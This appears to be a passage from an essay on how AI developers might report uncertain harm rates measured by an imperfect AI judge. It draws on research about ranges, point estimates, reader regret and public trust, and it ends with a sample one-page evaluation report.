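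The analyst could avoid this problem by publishing all the data, although Andrews and Shapiro point out that this would make papers unnecessary. For a judge, the number of flags and the number of outputs fit on one line, so there is little reason to omit them. It is harder to decide how to report what the developer believes about the judge's accuracy.

### The case for a range

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. He thinks they are routine in economic policy analysis because other scientists reward strong, novel findings and the public rewards simple answers. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, which he has called the law of decreasing credibility. A range shows what the data and defensible assumptions can establish without the stronger assumptions needed to get a single number.

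He lists six practices that contribute to the problem. The examples on the right apply them to harm rates:

| Practice | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction that may be false | A developer reports the flag rate as the harm rate because others do |
| Duelling certitudes | Different assumptions lead to contradictory predictions | A developer claims 1.5% and a critic claims 2.5%, and neither mentions the judge's specificity |
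| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions to reach a chosen conclusion | A developer lowers the ceiling on specificity until the model passes |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst extrapolates from untenable assumptions | A developer reuses a judge's accuracy on short chats for long agent tasks |
| Illogical certitude | A logical error leads to an unfounded conclusion | A developer calls a model harmless because 100 tests found no harm |
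| Media overreach | News coverage is premature or exaggerated | A headline gives one figure from a preliminary test |

Manski also rejects the argument that scientists should choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. He knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he doubts that choosing one leads to better decisions. The simplest hypothesis about a judge is that it is equally accurate on every model, but this was badly wrong in Fiedler's tests.

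Climate policy is one of his examples of a choice that needs numbers. Moderate cuts in emissions cost less than aggressive ones but allow more warming and more potential damage. Economists compare the options using integrated assessment models, which link emissions to the climate and the climate to the economy. A policy-maker who receives a single projection sees only one version of this trade-off. If another credible model projects much more damage, whoever chose the first model has in effect chosen the policy. Similarly, an evaluation team that reports a harm rate of 1.86% has effectively told a committee with a 2% threshold to release the model, and the committee may not realize that the figure depends on the team's prior.

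Uncertainty can also disappear after the analysts finish their work. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The intelligence assessments expressed uncertainty, but the dossier left out these warnings or didn't make them clear enough. An official inquiry found no deliberate distortion but considered this a serious weakness. The intelligence committee had wanted a dispassionate assessment, while the government wanted a document to support its policy. A safety team and a company's marketing department may have a similar conflict. Reporting a range doesn't prevent that conflict, but deleting one end of the range is more obvious than deleting a caveat.

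### The case for a point estimate

If a range straddles the threshold and the evaluation team refuses to say which harm rates are more likely, the reader has to decide, usually knowing less about the judge than the team does. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a study of climate projections, describes a common conflict between communicators, who prefer to be vague, and audiences, who prefer precision. The audience's preference is reasonable, because a team can use a wide range to avoid responsibility for a judgement it is well placed to make.

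Readers may also turn a range into a single number without saying so. In *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, McDowell and Kause (2021) showed 1,717 online participants information about two fictional allergy drugs. Some read, for example, that 40 out of 100 people on a drug would have strong allergic reactions, while others read that 30 to 50 would. The researchers then asked for a best estimate. Of the answers from people who had seen a range, 64.7% were the midpoint, another 11.2% were within 5 of it, 5.7% were the upper end, and 5.7% were the lower end.

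A developer might publish only the range to avoid choosing a prior, but most readers would then act as if every harm rate in it were equally likely. In the running example, they would use the midpoint, 2.07%, which is just above the threshold. Other readers might focus on the upper end and use 3.60%, as under the worst-case rule. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites earlier studies of risk estimates in which people saw the upper limit as the most reliable figure. People with a stake in the decision can also quote whichever end suits them.

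Another argument is that analysts often know more than the range shows. In the earlier example, the committee would not learn of the three false alarms on 300 harmless outputs if analysts reported only the range.

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis proposes giving a precise estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much the estimate would probably change with more thought or evidence. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine that he would expect to change by 6 percentage points after another five hours of work. He prefers this to "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely", because rounding removes information and people interpret verbal descriptions differently. He cites research in which even mediocre forecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities to one of seven values.

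Lewis considers the objection that a decision shouldn't depend on whether a rough guess is 10% or 12%. He replies that if it does, the guess deserves more work, and if there is no time for that, the unrounded figure is still the best to use. In the running example, rounding 1.86% to 2% would remove the reason to release. Instead of rounding, the developer should say that learning the judge's specificity would move the estimate by about 0.6 percentage points on average, and that the new estimate would be between 0.63% and 3.07%.

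However, resilience depends on the kind of evidence. Another million flags would barely move the 1.86%, but a few hundred expert labels could easily move it above the threshold. A developer who describes the estimate as robust to more testing would mislead nearly everyone, even though the claim is true of more flags. The estimate of resilience also comes from the same prior as the harm rate, so a poor prior can make both wrong.

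### What a simplified report can cost

Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, study how much harm a simplified report can do. In their model, an analyst starts with a prior and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The readers are also Bayesians, but they have their own priors and face different decisions. If the analyst reports the full posterior, each reader can replace the analyst's prior with their own:

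reader's posterior ∝ (reader's prior / analyst's prior) × analyst's posterior

The symbol ∝ means that the reader then rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Under the model's assumptions, seeing the data wouldn't help the reader make a better decision.

Analysts usually report something simpler, such as an estimate and its standard error, which readers treat as describing a normal distribution. A reader who takes this approximation to be exact may choose the wrong action. Andrews and Shapiro measure the harm by the reader's regret:

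regret = expected loss from the chosen action − expected loss from the best action

Both averages use the posterior that the reader would have had with the full report. Andrews and Shapiro prove an upper bound on this regret for a whole audience. They find the bound by looking for the reader and pair of actions where one action seems at least as good as the other under the simplified report but is worse by the largest possible amount under the full one. Adding more actions can't increase the regret. If the audience is varied enough, some reader has a regret equal to the bound.

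The regret depends heavily on the decision. Suppose a flat prior on the judge's accuracy gives a developer a posterior mean of 1.86% for the harm rate, but readers take the midpoint of the range, 2.07%, as the mean. If damage is proportional to the harm rate, only readers with thresholds between those two figures will choose wrongly, and their regret is at most 0.21 percentage points.

Suppose the developer has judged a million outputs and reports a harm rate of 1.86%, the correct posterior mean, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. That standard error covers only sampling error and omits uncertainty about the judge. Under the full posterior, there is a 44% chance that the rate is above 2%, but a reader of the report would conclude that it is almost certainly below. If releasing a model that exceeds the limit means a loss of 10 units and holding a model needlessly means a loss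 of 1, the expected loss is 4.4 units for releasing and 0.56 for holding. A reader who releases the model therefore has a regret of 3.84 units, nearly four times the loss from a needless hold.

Because the exact bound can be hard to calculate, Andrews and Shapiro also offer a simpler measure, the signed Kolmogorov distance. It compares two distributions by their cumulative probability, the chance that the unknown quantity is at or below a given value. The distance is the largest amount by which the first distribution's cumulative probability exceeds the second's, plus the largest amount by which the second's exceeds the first's. It is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1. For a broad class of readers, the worst regret lies between two multiples of this distance. The class excludes readers whose losses or priors repeatedly rise and fall as the unknown quantity increases, an exclusion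 that seems reasonable for harm rates.

The paper's main example is based on a real experiment with phone calls encouraging people to vote. For the effect of a call on turnout, the distance was about 0.005, so a normal approximation was a good summary. For the developer's report of 1.86% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the distance would be about 0.95.

The same approximation was much worse for the cost of each extra vote, which a local campaign manager might care about more. Andrews and Shapiro imagined managers with different priors dividing a budget between phone calls and a rally. Two of them would spend everything on calls if they relied on the approximation, but nothing on calls if they had the full posterior. The mistake raised their chances of losing the election by 3.6 and 4.6 percentage points. Managers who were very optimistic or very pessimistic about phone calls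 were unaffected, because they would have made the same choice with either report. A misleading harm-rate report would likewise do the most damage to readers who were close to undecided.

Andrews and Shapiro recommend reporting the usual estimate and standard error if the bound on regret is smaller than the benefit of following convention, and reporting the full posterior otherwise. A developer following this rule would still have to judge how large that benefit is, but it would at least have to check the approximation first.

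### Readers who disagree about the judge

The reweighting formula requires readers to agree on how likely the data are for each value of the unknown quantity. If that quantity is the harm rate alone, readers who disagree about the judge's accuracy also disagree about that likelihood. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% and the judge's sensitivity is 82.5%. A reader who thinks the specificity is 99% expects the judge to flag 2.6% of outputs, while one who thinks it is 98% expects 3.6%. A flag rate of 3.0% is surprisingly high for the first reader and surprisingly low for the second.

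A distribution over harm rates therefore isn't enough for these readers. A harm rate of 2.65%, for example, could be based on a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 95%, or on a specificity of 98.8% and a sensitivity of 70%. A reader who thinks specificities above 99% are unlikely would want to give the first pair less weight, but can't if the report has already combined the two.

Andrews and Shapiro's assumption has no downside if the report covers every unknown that affects the data. In their voting example, those unknowns are the turnout rates of people who did and didn't get a call. For the developer, they are the harm rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, reported together. Readers also need to know the developer's prior, because they can't replace a prior they haven't seen.

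A full three-way distribution would be too much for most readers, but specificity matters most here, and a short table covers it. With all sensitivities from 70% to 95% equally likely, the average harm rates are:

| Judge's specificity | Average harm rate |
|---|---|
| 97.5% to 98.0% | 0.94% |
| 98.0% to 98.5% | 1.56% |
| 98.5% to 99.0% | 2.17% |
| 99.0% to 99.5% | 2.77% |

Readers can multiply each harm rate by the probability they give to that row and add up the results. Equal probabilities give the developer's 1.86%. A regulator who gives the rows probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gets 2.17% and would hold the model. A reader who gives them the same probabilities in reverse order gets 1.56% and would release it. The regulator and this reader can see that their disagreement is about false alarms.

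The model assumes that all readers are Bayesians, so it gives no reason to publish the range. A reader who uses the worst-case rule needs the upper bound of 3.60%, and one who uses minimax regret needs both ends. If the audience includes such readers, a posterior is incomplete without the range.

### Effects on trust

Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts on topics such as climate change and immigration, which expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. According to a summary by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*,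 verbal uncertainty lowered trust in the figures and their source, while numerical ranges didn't. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as contested as AI.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics. A numerical range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source. In the study of allergy drugs, ratings for a range and a single figure differed by only 0.01 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.12).

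In the same study, trust was slightly lower (by 0.13 points) for two conflicting study results than for a single figure. Stedtnitz and colleagues also report that people react most negatively to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts. A developer who publishes estimates under two priors should therefore explain that both come from the same test and differ only in what they assume about the judge.

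Trust also depends on what happens later. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues asked 2,165 adults in Britain about a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine. Some participants read only that the vaccine was 90% effective, and others also read that its true effectiveness was very likely between 83% and 97%. A third group read an explanation of why the manufacturer couldn't be exact. Other participants read matching versions about serious side effects, with an estimate of 2 in 10,000 and a range of 1 to 6 in 10,000.

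Adding a range didn't lower people's willingness to get the vaccine. The only significant negative effect came from the version that explained the uncertainty about side effects, which lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by 0.16 on a seven-point scale. Participants then read that, after a few months of use, the results were at the bad end of the range, with 83% effectiveness or 6 serious side effects in 10,000.

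Only 11% of people who had seen just the 90% estimate said the new effectiveness figure was about what they expected, compared with 30% of those who had also seen the range. For side effects, the shares were 36% and 46%. After the bad news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were also significantly more willing to get the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. The result for side effects was similar but not quite significant.

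A developer that reports a range might get the same protection if a model turns out to be more harmful after release than in testing, as with the worst of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. But the experiment tested only bad news that fell inside the range, so a developer whose range is too narrow can't expect the same benefit. It may lose more trust than if it had made no claim about its uncertainty.

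People may also react with more hostility to an AI company. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites a study in which people often blamed uncertainty about a risk on experts' incompetence or self-interest. People have an obvious reason to suspect self-interest when a company hopes to profit from a release.

### Effects on decisions

People can trust a figure and still use it badly. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred investments with a single growth forecast to ones with a range, especially if the range was wide or included a possible loss. In one experiment from this project, 246 people in Britain could invest up to an imaginary £5,000 in each of a series of funds. They invested an average of £2,371 in funds with a single forecast, such as 3%, and £2,137 in funds with a range around the same figure, such as 1% to 5%.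 The gap was smaller, but still present, when a statement warned that the investment could lose value.

This preference seems to depend on comparison. When 632 participants made their first decisions, before they had seen both kinds of forecast, the amounts they invested did not differ significantly between the two. A regulator who reads only one report may therefore not mind a range, but one who compares reports may favour a developer who claims a harm rate of exactly 1.9%. If so, honest developers would be at a disadvantage unless every developer had to report a range. The preference also disappeared when participants saw how far earlier forecasts had been from the actual results, so a regulator could ask companies to publish their past forecasts and errors.

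These investment decisions don't show which format leads to better choices, because the forecasts had the same midpoint and investing less in an uncertain fund can be sensible. The vaccine and allergy studies have the same limitation because they measured intentions. A 2012 weather study is more relevant. Stedtnitz and colleagues report that giving people information about the uncertainty in forecasts led them to take more precautions when these were appropriate and fewer when they were unnecessary. They also cite a 2011 study in which people were less willing to act on climate change when they saw a range for the chance of extreme weather instead of a single figure.

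Reporting a range alone may not make readers less certain. In the allergy study, participants who saw a 20-point range rated the information as no less certain than those who saw a single number, with an average difference of 0.02 on a five-point scale. This may be partly because the single-number group had also read about uncertainty, about which patients would benefit. Still, most people remembered both ends of the range, so they seem to have noticed it.

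Reporting no number was worse. When McDowell and Kause told participants that there were too few studies to make an estimate, they typically guessed that the drug would reduce reactions by 30% to 50% compared with a placebo. Their guesses were an average of 15 points from the median, compared with 4 points for people who saw a range. Participants given no number rated the information as less trustworthy but were no less willing to take the drug. A developer that says only that its tests were inconclusive might therefore leave readers with a more favourable impression than the evidence justifies, though people may be less optimistic about an AI model than about a medicine.

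All these experiments studied members of the public, who may read a range differently from a regulator or a safety team. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* claims that most policy-makers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers and warns that a long list of uncertainties won't necessarily help them. It recommends identifying the uncertainties that matter most to the decision. In the running example, that means highlighting the uncertainty in the judge's specificity.

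### A model report

A report on the running example could fit on one page:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Test result | The judge flagged 300 of 10,000 outputs, or 3.0% |
| Assumptions | The judge's sensitivity is between 70% and 95%, and its specificity is between 97.5% and 99.5%. Nobody has checked these limits on this model's outputs |
| Harm-rate range | 0.54% to 3.60%, or about 0.2% to 4.1% after allowing for sampling error |
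| Estimate with a flat prior on the judge's accuracy | 1.86%, with a 44% chance of exceeding 2% |
| Estimate with a flat prior on the harm-rate range | 2.07%, with a 52% chance of exceeding 2% |
| Where the decision changes | If sensitivity is 82.5%, the harm rate is below 2% when specificity is below about 98.6%, and above 2% when specificity is higher. The turning point is between 98.4% and 98.9% for other sensitivities |
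| Resilience | Learning the specificity would move the 1.86% estimate by about 0.6 points on average. More flags would barely change it |
| Most useful next step | Experts read the 300 flagged outputs and count the false alarms |

The developer should add the table of harm rates by specificity for readers with their own views of the judge. The developer should also explain why it chose the limits and the two priors, and whether it chose them before seeing the flags.

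The report gives the 2% threshold as a reference point but doesn't recommend a decision. The evaluation team can put any recommendation in a separate note that states the decision rule and any losses the team assumed. Readers with a different threshold or rule can then ignore the recommendation and still use the report.

Giving two estimates on opposite sides of the threshold may look evasive. A committee could fairly ask the team which prior it finds more credible, and the team should answer if it has evidence about the judge that favours one. Without such evidence, picking one would only make the report look more decisive. The two estimates differ by only 0.21 points, while the range is 3.06 points wide, so a reader who sees only the estimates might think the team knows the harm rate more precisely than it does. The report should therefore give the range first and include it in any summary.

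The turning point may also confuse readers, because a less accurate judge makes the model look safer. The report should explain why this happens. If there is room for only one sentence, the developer could write, "The harm rate is probably between 0.5% and 3.6%, and it is below our 2% limit only if at least about 140 of the 300 flags were false alarms."
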